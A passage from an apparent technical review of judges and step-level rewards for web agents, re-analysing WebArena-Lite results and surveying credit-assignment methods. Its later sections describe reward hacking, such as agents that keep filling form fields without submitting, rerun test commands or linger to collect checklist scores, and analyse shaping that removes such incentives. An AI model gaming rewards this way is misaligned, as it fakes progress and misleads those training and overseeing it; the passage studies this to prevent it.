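Zhang and colleagues report success rates of 40.52% with GPT-4o-mini and 47.01% with GPT-4o. They put WebArbiter's lead over Web-Shepherd at up to 6.4 percentage points, but they copied the results for Web-Shepherd and the unaided policies from Kim and colleagues.

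The two teams also seem to have used different numbers of tasks. WebArbiter's success rates on the shopping site, 37.78% with one policy and 44.44% with the other, match 17 and 20 successes out of 45 tasks, not 46. The same reasoning gives 35 tasks on the content-management site, 19 on the forum, 30 on GitLab and 26 on the map site, for a total of 155. *WebOperator* describes WebArena-Lite as having 155 tasks with exactly these site counts, so it and WebArbiter probably used the same shorter edition.

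The published averages also give each site equal weight, so one forum task counts as much as 2.4 shopping tasks. The next table instead gives success rates that weight every task equally. All WebArbiter figures except the published averages are calculated from its site percentages.

| Result | GPT-4o-mini as policy | GPT-4o as policy |
|---|---|---|
| Web-Shepherd-8B, 165 tasks | 34.55% | 39.39% |
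| WebArbiter-7B, published site average | 40.52% | 47.01% |
| WebArbiter-7B, 155 tasks | 40.65% | 46.45% |
| WebArbiter-7B, ten missing tasks counted as failures | 38.18% | 43.64% |
| WebArbiter-7B, ten missing tasks counted as successes | 44.24% | 49.70% |

WebArbiter would still lead if it had failed all ten missing tasks. The scores would be 63 tasks to 57 with GPT-4o-mini and 72 to 65 with GPT-4o, leads of 3.6 and 4.2 percentage points. That assumption is harsh if the shorter edition left those tasks out before any agent attempted them.

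A lead of six or seven tasks is still small. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* includes a comparison with the same totals, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 63 of the 165 tasks with written hints about the procedure and 57 without them. It completed 20 tasks only with the hints and 14 only without them, and a paired test gave *p* = 0.39, so a net difference of six tasks can easily be due to chance. The same test for the two judges would need their results on each task, which the copied percentages don't provide.

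Differences in the setup are another possible cause. Both teams tested GPT-4o-mini as a judge, so its results can be used to correct for these differences. With GPT-4o as the policy, the agent guided by this judge completed 44 of 165 tasks in one setup and 50 of 155 in the other. Web-Shepherd's success rate was 12.7 points above the GPT-4o-mini judge's in the same setup, and WebArbiter's was 14.2 points above, so most of WebArbiter's lead disappears. With GPT-4o-mini as the policy, the margins are 10.3 and 16.1 points, and WebArbiter's lead remains. The correction is rough because Kim and colleagues gave the GPT-4o-mini judge a checklist, whereas Zhang and colleagues probably had it compare pairs.

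### The pattern across sites

The table shows the number of completed tasks on each site. The second column gives the number of tasks in Web-Shepherd's test, followed by the number in WebArbiter's. The unaided results come from Web-Shepherd's test.

| Site | Tasks | GPT-4o-mini: alone | Web-Shepherd-8B | WebArbiter-7B | GPT-4o: alone | Web-Shepherd-8B | WebArbiter-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
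| Shopping | 46 / 45 | 10 | 12 | 17 | 11 | 14 | 20 |
| Content management | 35 / 35 | 8 | 16 | 15 | 11 | 15 | 15 |
| Forum | 21 / 19 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| GitLab | 32 / 30 | 11 | 13 | 14 | 18 | 15 | 17 |
| Map | 31 / 26 | 6 | 11 | 10 | 6 | 11 | 10 |

Nearly all of WebArbiter's lead comes from the shopping site, where it is ahead by five tasks with one policy and six with the other. The difference in setup probably explains little of this lead, because the GPT-4o-mini judge did about equally well there for both teams (10 tasks against 11, and 10 against 12). Zhang and colleagues attribute the lead to how much searching and inference these tasks require. However, Web-Shepherd's smaller 3B version completed 15 shopping tasks with GPT-4o-mini, three more than the 8B version and only two fewer than WebArbiter.

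On content management, the checklist judge does better by one task with GPT-4o-mini and equally well with GPT-4o. This is the only site where both tests have the same number of tasks. Zhang and colleagues explain that actions there follow standard patterns, which suit a checklist. That is plausible, since editing a product or running a report takes a predictable series of steps. But they offered this explanation after seeing the result, and a one-task difference is too small to need explaining.

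Zhang and colleagues write that WebArbiter nearly doubles the baseline on the map site by checking whether a search query fits the task. WebArbiter's success rate there is higher than Web-Shepherd's (38.46% against 35.48%), but Web-Shepherd completed one more task. Five of the ten missing tasks are map tasks, so WebArbiter's higher rate could come entirely from being tested on fewer tasks.

GitLab is the most relevant site for the claim about brittle checklists, because both of Zhang and colleagues' cases against Web-Shepherd come from it. But in the search results, WebArbiter leads on GitLab by only one task with GPT-4o-mini and two with GPT-4o, and Web-Shepherd-3B tied it at 17 tasks with GPT-4o. The mistakes in the GitLab cases are real, but they don't seem to have caused many tasks to fail.

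### Two kinds of error in the success rate

The program that checks the results also makes mistakes. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, reviewers examined the attempts marked as failed in four GPT-5.5 runs. In each run, the program had rejected 9 to 14 tasks that the agent had completed, or 5.45 to 8.49% of all tasks. Many of these attempts had a correct answer in the wrong format. The reviewers did not examine the attempts marked as successful, so the number of wrongly accepted attempts is unknown.

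If a strict text comparison rejects correct answers about equally often for both judges, the comparison between the judges is still fair. But the judge also selects the action that gives the agent's answer, so a judge that tends to select short answers could pass the text comparison more often without guiding the agent any better. Someone would have to review the agent's attempts under both judges to rule this out.

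### Live results against benchmark results

On the WebArena states in WebPRMBench, GPT-4o-mini ranks the correct action first more often than Web-Shepherd-8B does (56.72% against 43.88%), but Web-Shepherd-8B did better as a judge in live search. With GPT-4o-mini as the policy, the agent completed 57 of 165 tasks when Web-Shepherd-8B was the judge. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, the agent completed 40 of 165 tasks in the same test and 38 of 155 in Zhang and colleagues' test.

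Web-Shepherd's gains on live tasks cannot come from recognising explanations written in hindsight, because the same policy writes the reasons for all five candidate actions before it sees the result of any of them. The gains could still depend on the choice of policy, because GPT-4o-mini supplied some of the rejected actions in the training data and Web-Shepherd may have learned to recognise its mistakes. A policy from another developer would be a better test.

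### Stronger policies

A judge helps only if it chooses better than the policy would by itself. Let *p* be the probability that the policy's own choice is right, *c* the probability that at least one of the five candidates is right, and *j* the probability that the judge then picks a right one. The judge improves a single step if

*c* × *j* > *p*

A judge that helps a weak policy can harm a strong one. In an invented example where *j* is 0.8, the judge raises the probability of a right action from 0.6 to 0.72 for a policy with *p* = 0.6 and *c* = 0.9. For a stronger policy with *p* = 0.8 and *c* = 0.95, the same judge lowers it from 0.8 to 0.76.

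In the published results, GPT-4o-mini completed one more task when guided by the GPT-4o-mini judge with a checklist, but GPT-4o completed eight fewer. Without a judge, GPT-4o did best on GitLab, where it completed 18 of 32 tasks. With Web-Shepherd-8B as the judge, it completed 15. With WebArbiter, it completed 17 of 30, almost the same rate as without a judge.

GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is far behind the models of late 2026. No published search experiments seem to pair either trained judge with a newer policy. *WebOperator* also used GPT-4o, but its basic agent performed much better, so its results partly substitute for those of a stronger policy. The table lists them with the results of the two judges.

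| GPT-4o agent | Completed tasks |
|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, no judge | 52 of 165 (31.5%) |
| With Web-Shepherd-8B | 65 of 165 (39.4%) |
| With WebArbiter-7B | 72 of 155 (46.5%) |
| *WebOperator*, basic agent with one action per step | 74 of 155 (47.7%) |
| With a fitted action list and checks for invalid actions | 83 of 155 (53.5%) |
| With several candidate actions per step | 82 of 155 (52.9%) |
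| Full tree search | 93 of 155 (60.0%) |

The basic agent, which doesn't choose among candidates, completed two more tasks than WebArbiter's agent on what are probably the same 155 tasks. Offering only the actions possible on the current page, and rejecting invalid ones before execution, added another nine completed tasks. A simple program can thus catch some of the errors that a judge might catch, such as a click on an element that doesn't exist.

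The agent then completed one fewer task when it moved from one candidate to several, although it generated almost three times as many actions. The gain from choosing among candidates disappeared here with a better agent. A trained judge might still have helped, because this judge was a prompted GPT-4o, which is much worse than Web-Shepherd at ranking actions in Kim and colleagues' benchmark. The full system gained most of its remaining tasks from rules that combine the score with the type of action, so the 60% was not due to the judge alone.

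A newer policy doesn't guarantee a higher starting success rate either. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* reports that GPT-5.5 completed 26 to 31% of tasks according to the checking program, and 35 to 38% after human correction. GPT-4o did better in *WebOperator*'s setup. The setup can therefore matter more than the model, so success rates from different papers are a poor guide to which judge is best.

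GPT-5.5's failures suggest that a step judge could help. In the 102 failed attempts from its best run, the agent often scrolled back and forth, stopped before it had explored enough, or left forms incomplete. A judge that reads the history could give low scores to repeated useless scrolling or an early answer. Web-Shepherd would be less reliable at catching these errors because it tends to overlook what earlier actions achieved, and WebArbiter has not been tested on them.

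### Feedback instead of selection

Kim and colleagues also tested Web-Shepherd's written feedback, which GPT-4o-mini used to revise its actions. The agent completed 44 tasks (26.67%) with feedback from the 3B version and 46 (27.88%) with the 8B version, compared with 39 without feedback.

The gain of seven tasks with the 8B version is less than half the gain from having the same judge choose among five candidates. One reason may be that the agent considers alternatives only when the score drops, and then at most three actions in total. If the policy makes a mistake that doesn't lower the judge's score, the agent doesn't revise it.

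Kim and colleagues note that earlier work had found feedback on single steps unhelpful or even harmful. They suggest that their judge has learned to recognise typical signs of a poor action. But chance alone would produce a gain of seven tasks more than a third of the time. The test also doesn't separate the effect of the written feedback from the effect of retrying, since the judge picks the highest-scoring of up to three actions. A comparison with an agent that retries without seeing the feedback would separate the two.

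### Final score and success

A useful judge should give higher scores to attempts that end in success. Kim and colleagues checked this in the search results with Web-Shepherd-3B. To compare attempts, they subtracted the average score of the earlier steps from the score of the last one:

normalised final score = *r*ₜ − (*r*₁ + … + *r*ₜ₋₁) / (*t* − 1)

An attempt that scores 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 gets a result of 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, and one that stays at 0.3 throughout gets 0.

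When Web-Shepherd was the judge, attempts with a higher normalised score succeeded more often, so a developer could use a low score as a warning that an attempt has probably failed. Scores from GPT-4o-mini had no clear relation to success.

Kim and colleagues also conclude that Web-Shepherd is less prone to over-optimisation, in which a policy earns high scores without completing the task. The evidence is limited because it comes from search, where the policy can't learn to exploit the judge's errors as it can in training.

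### Running cost

Kim and colleagues price Web-Shepherd-3B at $4.67 per 1,000 instances, assuming an A100 graphics processor rented for $1.19 an hour. That is about 14 seconds of processor time per instance. An instance is probably one page with all its candidate actions, since the average input per instance is too long for a single prompt to the 3B model.

The paper's estimate that GPT-4o would cost about 100 times as much matches OpenAI's original 2024 price. At the later price of $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, GPT-4o would cost about $223, or 48 times as much. The paper's figure for GPT-4o-mini is also too high, which may be due to a mix-up, since the cost table lists GPT-4o-mini's correct cost, $13.37, for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

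Judging every step can still cost more than judging each attempt once. A typical training run in *OpenWebRL* (2026) makes 43,200 calls to GPT-4.1 to judge whole attempts, which costs about $545.50, or $12.63 per 1,000 attempts. If an attempt takes ten steps and each step counts as one instance, Web-Shepherd-3B would cost $46.70 per 1,000 attempts, nearly four times as much.

These figures exclude the cost of running the policy. Reward-guided search requires 20 outputs from the policy at every step, so when the policy is expensive, using a cheap judge saves only a small part of the total cost.

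## Step credit from task outcomes and page state

In reward-guided search, a judge scores each action. Developers can also compute step credit from what happened on the site, such as whether attempts that included the step succeeded or whether the shop's database now contains the right order. They use these methods mainly to train policies, and the natural baseline is training that rewards only the final outcome.

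### Training on final outcomes alone

In *WebAgent-R1*, Wei, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained web agents with a reward for task success and no step scores. On WebArena-Lite, the success rate of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 8.5% to 44.8%, and that of Qwen-2.5-3B from 6.1% to 33.9%. Part of the gain probably comes from a warm-up stage in which the models imitated demonstrations. The trained 8B model came close to GPT-4o guided by WebArbiter, which completed 46.5% of its tasks. The setups differ too much to rank the two, but the result is a strong baseline for methods that use step rewards.

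An agent learns nothing from an outcome reward on a task it always fails. WebRL, an earlier training framework, addresses this with a curriculum. According to *WEBSERV* (2025), WebRL's agents generate new tasks from their previous attempts, which can include tasks they sometimes complete. *WEBSERV* also warns that several of WebAgent-R1's agents can share one web server and interfere with each other. If one agent buys the last kettle, another can fail without making a mistake.

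*WebGym* (2026) uses an even simpler method. It discards failed attempts and makes every action in the successful ones more likely, including detours. This raised the success rate of a Qwen3-VL-8B agent on the test tasks from 26.2% to 42.9%. Training on live attempts also gives the agent examples of recovering from mistakes, which are rare in expert demonstrations. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) gives this as a main reason for letting agents practise.

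### Repeated continuations

The most direct way to value a step is the one behind Miao and colleagues' odds-of-success score, which is to let the agent finish the task several times from that point and count the successes:

value of a state = successful continuations / all continuations

credit for a step = value after the step − value before it

Suppose the agent is looking at the kettle results and finishes the task eight times from each of three states.

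| State | Successes out of 8 | Value | Credit for the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results page, no filter set | 5 | 0.625 | – |
| After ticking "Delivery by Friday" | 7 | 0.875 | +0.25 |
| After ticking "Free delivery" | 2 | 0.25 | −0.375 |

In the two successes after the wrong tick, the agent noticed its mistake and corrected it. The credit therefore depends on the agent as well as the action. An agent that always checks its filters might succeed eight times out of eight, and the wrong tick would look harmless.

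With only eight continuations, the 0.625 also has a standard error of about 0.17, so the credit of +0.25 could easily be noise. Scoring every step of a ten-step attempt this way takes about 360 further actions (8 × (9 + 8 + … + 1)), and the site must return to the same state before each continuation.

### Values from tree search

Putta, Mills and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Q*, reduce the cost by letting one attempt update many steps. Their program builds a tree of web pages. It follows a branch, lets the agent finish the task, and passes the result *R* (1 for success, 0 for failure) back to every action on the path:

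new value = (old value × *N* + *R*) / (*N* + 1)

Here *N* is the number of earlier attempts that included the action. If three of four attempts succeeded, the value is 0.75, and a failure on the fifth lowers it to (0.75 × 4 + 0) / 5 = 0.6. When the program picks the next branch, it adds a bonus for actions it has rarely tried, so one early failure doesn't rule out a good action.

In addition to using outcomes, the training has the base model rank the candidate actions by how useful they seem. Each action's final value is a weighted average of its search value and this ranking. When two actions on the same page differ enough in value, they become a training pair. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) then makes the higher-valued action more likely relative to the other.

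Putta and colleagues tested the method on restaurant bookings on the live site OpenTable.

| Llama-3-70B agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 18.6% |
| Trained on 600 successful attempts | 67.2% |
| Then DPO on whole attempts | 71.8% |
| DPO on steps, with values from outcomes only | 75.2% |
| DPO on steps, with outcomes and the model's ranking | 81.7% |
| The same agent with tree search during the test | 95.4% |

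Most of the improvement came from imitating successful attempts. Step values from outcomes added 3.4 percentage points over training on whole attempts, and the model's ranking of steps added another 6.5. Even in this system, the model's judgments of steps contributed more than the search statistics did. The outcomes also depended partly on judgment, because GPT-4V decided whether each booking had succeeded.

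On WebShop, a simulated shop, training on individual steps gave only 0.9 points more than training on whole attempts. Putta and colleagues attribute the small gain to WebShop's shorter tasks, which take 6.8 steps on average, compared with 13.9 on OpenTable. This fits the general argument for step credit, since shorter tasks have fewer steps that could have caused a failure.

Like Koh and colleagues' tree search, this one has to undo actions to explore other branches, which many live sites don't allow.

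### Values from logged attempts

Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Digi-Q*, train a policy without any new attempts. They use a log of earlier attempts by a phone agent, including 1,296 at web shopping tasks. From this log, a model learns to predict *Q*(*s*, *a*), the future reward to expect after action *a* in state *s*. The loss for one logged step is

(*Q*(*s*, *a*) − *r* − γ*V*(*s*′))²

where *r* is the reward at that step, *s*′ is the next state and *V*(*s*′) is its predicted value. The discount factor γ, usually just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. If placing the order earns a reward, the checkout page gains value first, then the cart page, then the product page. A good search in a failed attempt can get credit because other attempts succeeded from similar results pages.

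For each logged screen, the current policy then proposes 16 actions. It learns to imitate the action with the highest *Q*, but only if that *Q* exceeds the state's average value.

The resulting agent completed 58.0% of the tasks in the web shopping test. DigiRL, an older method, completed 47.6% when trained on logged attempts alone and 57.3% when it could also practise live. When Bai and colleagues trained *Q* directly on each attempt's later rewards, without *V*(*s*′), the success rate was 37.5%, so passing value back step by step seems to matter a great deal here.

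The comparison with DigiRL is less certain. Some shopping sites had started blocking agents since March 2024, which would lower newer results, but Bai and colleagues also collected a log with more successes, which would raise them. As on OpenTable, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Pro) labeled each attempt a success or failure.

### Different actions from the same page

*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) assigns credit to individual steps without a value model. The agent attempts each task eight times from the same starting point. A program then finds pages that occur more than once and compares the agent's actions on them.

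In their WebShop example, the agent reaches the same results page in two attempts. In one, it opens the second item, which is the wrong one, then goes back, opens the first item and buys it. In the other, it clicks "Next page" and never finds the product. An action's return is γ to the power of the number of steps until success, or 0 if the attempt fails. The table uses γ = 0.95.

| Action on the results page | Steps until success | Return | Return − mean |
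|---|---|---|---|
| Open the first item | 1 | 0.95 | +0.35 |
| Open the second item | 3 | 0.86 | +0.25 |
| Go to the next page | Never | 0 | −0.60 |

The order is sensible, but the wrong item still gets positive credit because the agent recovered. "Next page" gets a large penalty from a single failure, even though a later mistake may have caused that failure. More attempts would reduce these errors.

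Training adds this step credit to the credit for the whole attempt. With both, a Qwen2.5-7B agent completed 75.2% of the WebShop tasks, compared with 66.1% when GRPO used only whole attempts. For the 1.5B model, the figures were 67.4% and 56.8%. All four are averages over three runs. The comparison used to assign step credit takes 0.54 seconds of a training round of about six minutes, or 0.15%. The paper prints "< 0.002%", apparently a fraction that was not converted to a percentage.

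The method depends on pages recurring. *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a step gets no such credit if its page is unique in the batch, or if every action on that page led to the same return. In a text-based household simulation, fewer than 35% of the groups that Feng and colleagues formed contained only one step. Live pages with rotating adverts would probably match less often.

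*STAPO* (2026) requires structured observations to match exactly, but free-text observations only need to be similar. On websites, this looser matching can credit the wrong step. Two checkout pages may look the same even though one cart contains the wrong kettle, and the comparison would then credit the last click for a difference that arose much earlier.

### Program checks at milestones

A program can also check the site's state during an attempt. For the kettle, it might check that the results are limited to Friday delivery, that the cart contains the cheapest suitable kettle, and that the orders table contains a matching order. Someone has to write these checks for every task, and the program needs access to the site's data. *ERA* (2025), which trains agents for simulated household and manipulation tasks, rewards each subgoal only the first time the agent reaches it.

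Language models can write milestones more cheaply. *CM2* estimates that annotating one recorded attempt costs about $0.10, but another model then has to judge whether the agent has reached each milestone. *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* reports WebShop scores of 74.7 with outcome rewards, 75.4 with process rewards and 81.9 with its own milestones, all under the same training algorithm.

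*StainFlow* (2026), a competing system, argues that these milestones can be incomplete when there are few successes early in training. A fixed set can also miss progress made through a shortcut or a different order of actions. This is the same single-route error as in the demonstrations, and a program will repeat it every time. Checking whether the right kettle is in the cart, regardless of how it got there, avoids this error.

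### What a redesign breaks and what an auditor can inspect

| Source of credit | Needs | What a redesign breaks | Record for an auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final outcome | Many attempts, some successful, and a success check | The check, if it reads page elements | One result per attempt |
| Repeated continuations | Restarts from any step | Values from the old site | Success counts and the continuations behind them |
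| Tree search | Restarts or a way to undo actions | The stored tree | Attempts and successes for each action |
| Logged attempts | A large log with results | The log and the values learned from it | A predicted value without reasons |
| Same-page comparison | Several attempts from one start, with recurring pages | Matches between old and new pages | Rival actions and what followed them |
| Program checks | Data access and code for each task | Checks that name a URL, label or removed page | Pass or fail for each milestone |

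Apart from the program checks, these methods don't assume in advance where a function is. If the kettle shop renames its "Kitchen" menu, new attempts produce new values, and nobody has to rewrite a criterion. But collecting these attempts takes time, and a policy trained on the old site can still fail on the new one, as Ishmam and Marino found with their altered sites. Digi-Q is the most vulnerable to such changes because its advantage is avoiding new attempts.

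A database check can still work after a complete change of page layout, if the shop still stores its orders the same way. It also leaves the most useful record, because an auditor can rerun it on a saved copy of the database and get the same answer. The other records show what followed an action but not why. An auditor who sees that two of eight continuations succeeded after "Free delivery" must still read the failures to learn that the kettle would have arrived on Monday.

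### When a judge's score becomes the reward

Neither Kim and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues trained a policy with their judge. WebArbiter would also need an adapter for this, because it gives no score. The best-documented experiment in training an agent with a judge was done on phones. In *GUI-Shepherd*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2025) trained a judge on 52,000 actions that people had labelled as helping or not helping with the task. They then rewarded the agent at every step of its training with the judge's score, plus a smaller reward for correct formatting.

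| Agent based on UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Completed AndroidWorld tasks |
|---|---|
| Before training | 38 of 116 (32.8%) |
| Trained on outcomes | 43 of 116 (37.0%) |
| Untrained, with the judge choosing among three actions | 44 of 116 (37.9%) |
| Trained on the judge's step scores | 47 of 116 (40.5%) |

Step rewards did best, but they beat outcome rewards by only four tasks, and two independent runs would differ by that much by chance more than half the time. Half of the judge's training examples also came from AndroidWorld, so the test doesn't show how the judge would do in an unfamiliar environment.

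Chen and colleagues also varied the quality of the labels, but only in the setup where the judge chose actions. With GPT-4o's labels, 86% of which were correct in a sample of 100, the agent completed one more task than it did alone. With human labels (98% correct), it completed four more. These differences are small but in the expected direction. Peng and colleagues checked WebArbiter's training data and found a far higher error rate than the 14% in the sample of GPT-4o's labels.

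Other systems combine step scores with the task outcome. *ClawGUI* (2026) adds the step score to the outcome reward, and Shang and colleagues add theirs to GRPO's outcome advantage. *ProgRM* (2025) trains a model to predict progress towards the goal. Phone agents trained with this model did better than those trained with an outcome reward model.

The weight of the step reward matters. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* tested several weights for its subgoal reward on WebArena-Lite. Success was 30.9 to 32.1% with weights of 0 to 0.1 and highest, at 36.4%, with a weight of 0.3. With large weights, the agent pursued subgoals at the expense of the task. The evidence for 0.3 is weak, because the percentages match 51, 53 and 60 of 165 tasks, a gain of at most nine tasks over the weights of 0 to 0.1.

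Agents can also learn to collect step rewards without finishing the task. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, warns that an agent rewarded for filling in form fields will keep filling them in and never submit the form. It recommends rewarding steps only if the agent reaches the real goal. This removes the incentive to stop early, but good steps in failed attempts then earn no credit.

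*Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) describes a similar trick by agents that use tools. If a judge rewards repeated attempts to fix a problem, the agent can get more reward by running the same test command several times. The system counters this with program checks that penalise repetition and never give a positive reward, so the agent can't use the checks to increase its reward.

In experiments on reasoning models, *ScalePRM* (2025) found that solutions grew longer when the reward combined the average step score with the final verdict. Another method divided the step rewards by the number of steps, and the model learned to write its whole solution as one step, so normalising for length can replace one way of exploiting the reward with another.

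### Why paying a checklist score rewards lingering

A checklist score is especially easy to exploit because it measures total progress, including earlier steps. Suppose the kettle task needs three actions (search, filter and buy), and each completes one of three checklist items, so the scores are 0.33, 0.67 and 1. The agent has at most ten steps and receives the score as a reward at each step.

| Attempt | Rewards | Total |
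|---|---|---|
| Search, filter, buy | 0.33 + 0.67 + 1 | 2.00 |
| Search, filter, then eight pointless clicks | 0.33 + 9 × 0.67 | 6.33 |
| Search, filter, seven pointless clicks, then buy | 0.33 + 8 × 0.67 + 1 | 6.67 |

The agent that never buys a kettle earns three times as much as the one that buys it directly. A success bonus makes buying more attractive than not buying, but it adds the same amount to the first and last rows, so the agent still does best by waiting until the final step to buy. Discounting later rewards helps only if the bonus is large. With γ = 0.9, the bonus has to exceed about 5.7 before buying at once is best.

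The judge in *GUI-Shepherd* rates whether each action helps, so an accurate judge of that kind would pay nothing for the pointless clicks.

### Paying for the change in score

Potential-based shaping removes this incentive by paying for the change in a state's score. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that it leaves the best policy unchanged. If Φ(*s*) is the score of state *s*, the payment for moving from *s*ₜ to *s*ₜ₊₁ is

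γΦ(*s*ₜ₊₁) − Φ(*s*ₜ)

The agent receives this on top of the task reward. For an attempt with three steps, the discounted payments add up to

[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + γ²[γΦ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₂)] = γ³Φ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₀)

The scores of *s*₁ and *s*₂ each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel. The intermediate scores cancel this way in attempts of any length. If the final state always has a score of 0, only −Φ(*s*₀) is left. Every attempt at the task starts from the same state, so every policy loses the same amount and the ranking of policies doesn't change.

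In the kettle task with γ = 1, searching and filtering now add 0.33 each, a pointless click adds 0, and ending the attempt subtracts 0.67. These amounts total 0 whether or not the agent buys the kettle, so the attempts' total rewards differ only by the reward for success. With γ = 0.9, each pointless click at a score of 0.67 subtracts about 0.07.

A wrong score cancels in the same way. Suppose the judge gives 0.80 to the page after the wrong tick, "Free delivery", and 0.67 to the page after the right one, "Delivery by Friday". The wrong tick adds 0.47 to the agent's reward and the right one adds 0.33, but the agent later loses 0.80 after the wrong tick and 0.67 after the right one. In both cases, the rewards from the judge's scores add up to 0 over the whole attempt, so the right tick wins because it leads to the reward for success.

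The error can still slow learning down. A method that learns values from one step to the next receives the 0.47 immediately, while the deduction that cancels it and the failed order come later. It may rank the wrong tick higher until enough attempts have carried that information back. An accurate score speeds learning up because it also arrives early. But if a method such as GRPO uses only the total reward of each attempt, the step rewards cancel in that total and have no effect on the update.

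The guarantee holds under these conditions:

- **The score belongs to the state.** Web-Shepherd scores a proposed action on the current page. For shaping, it would have to score the page that the agent reached, together with the history, which then counts as part of the state.
- **Each score is used unchanged.** Web-Shepherd's responses vary, so the trainer should store each state's score and use the same number when the agent enters the state and when it leaves.
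- **The discount factor is the same** in the payments and in the training objective.
- **Every ending has a score of 0,** including giving up and running out of steps. If the final score stays, it works as a bonus, and an agent could earn it by persuading the judge that the wrong kettle is the right one.
- **The training gets far enough.** The result concerns the best policy, and a short training run may stop before it finds that policy.

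Shaping also preserves any fault in the task reward. If the checking program accepts an order for any kettle, the policy with the highest reward can still order the wrong one, even if the checklist is accurate.
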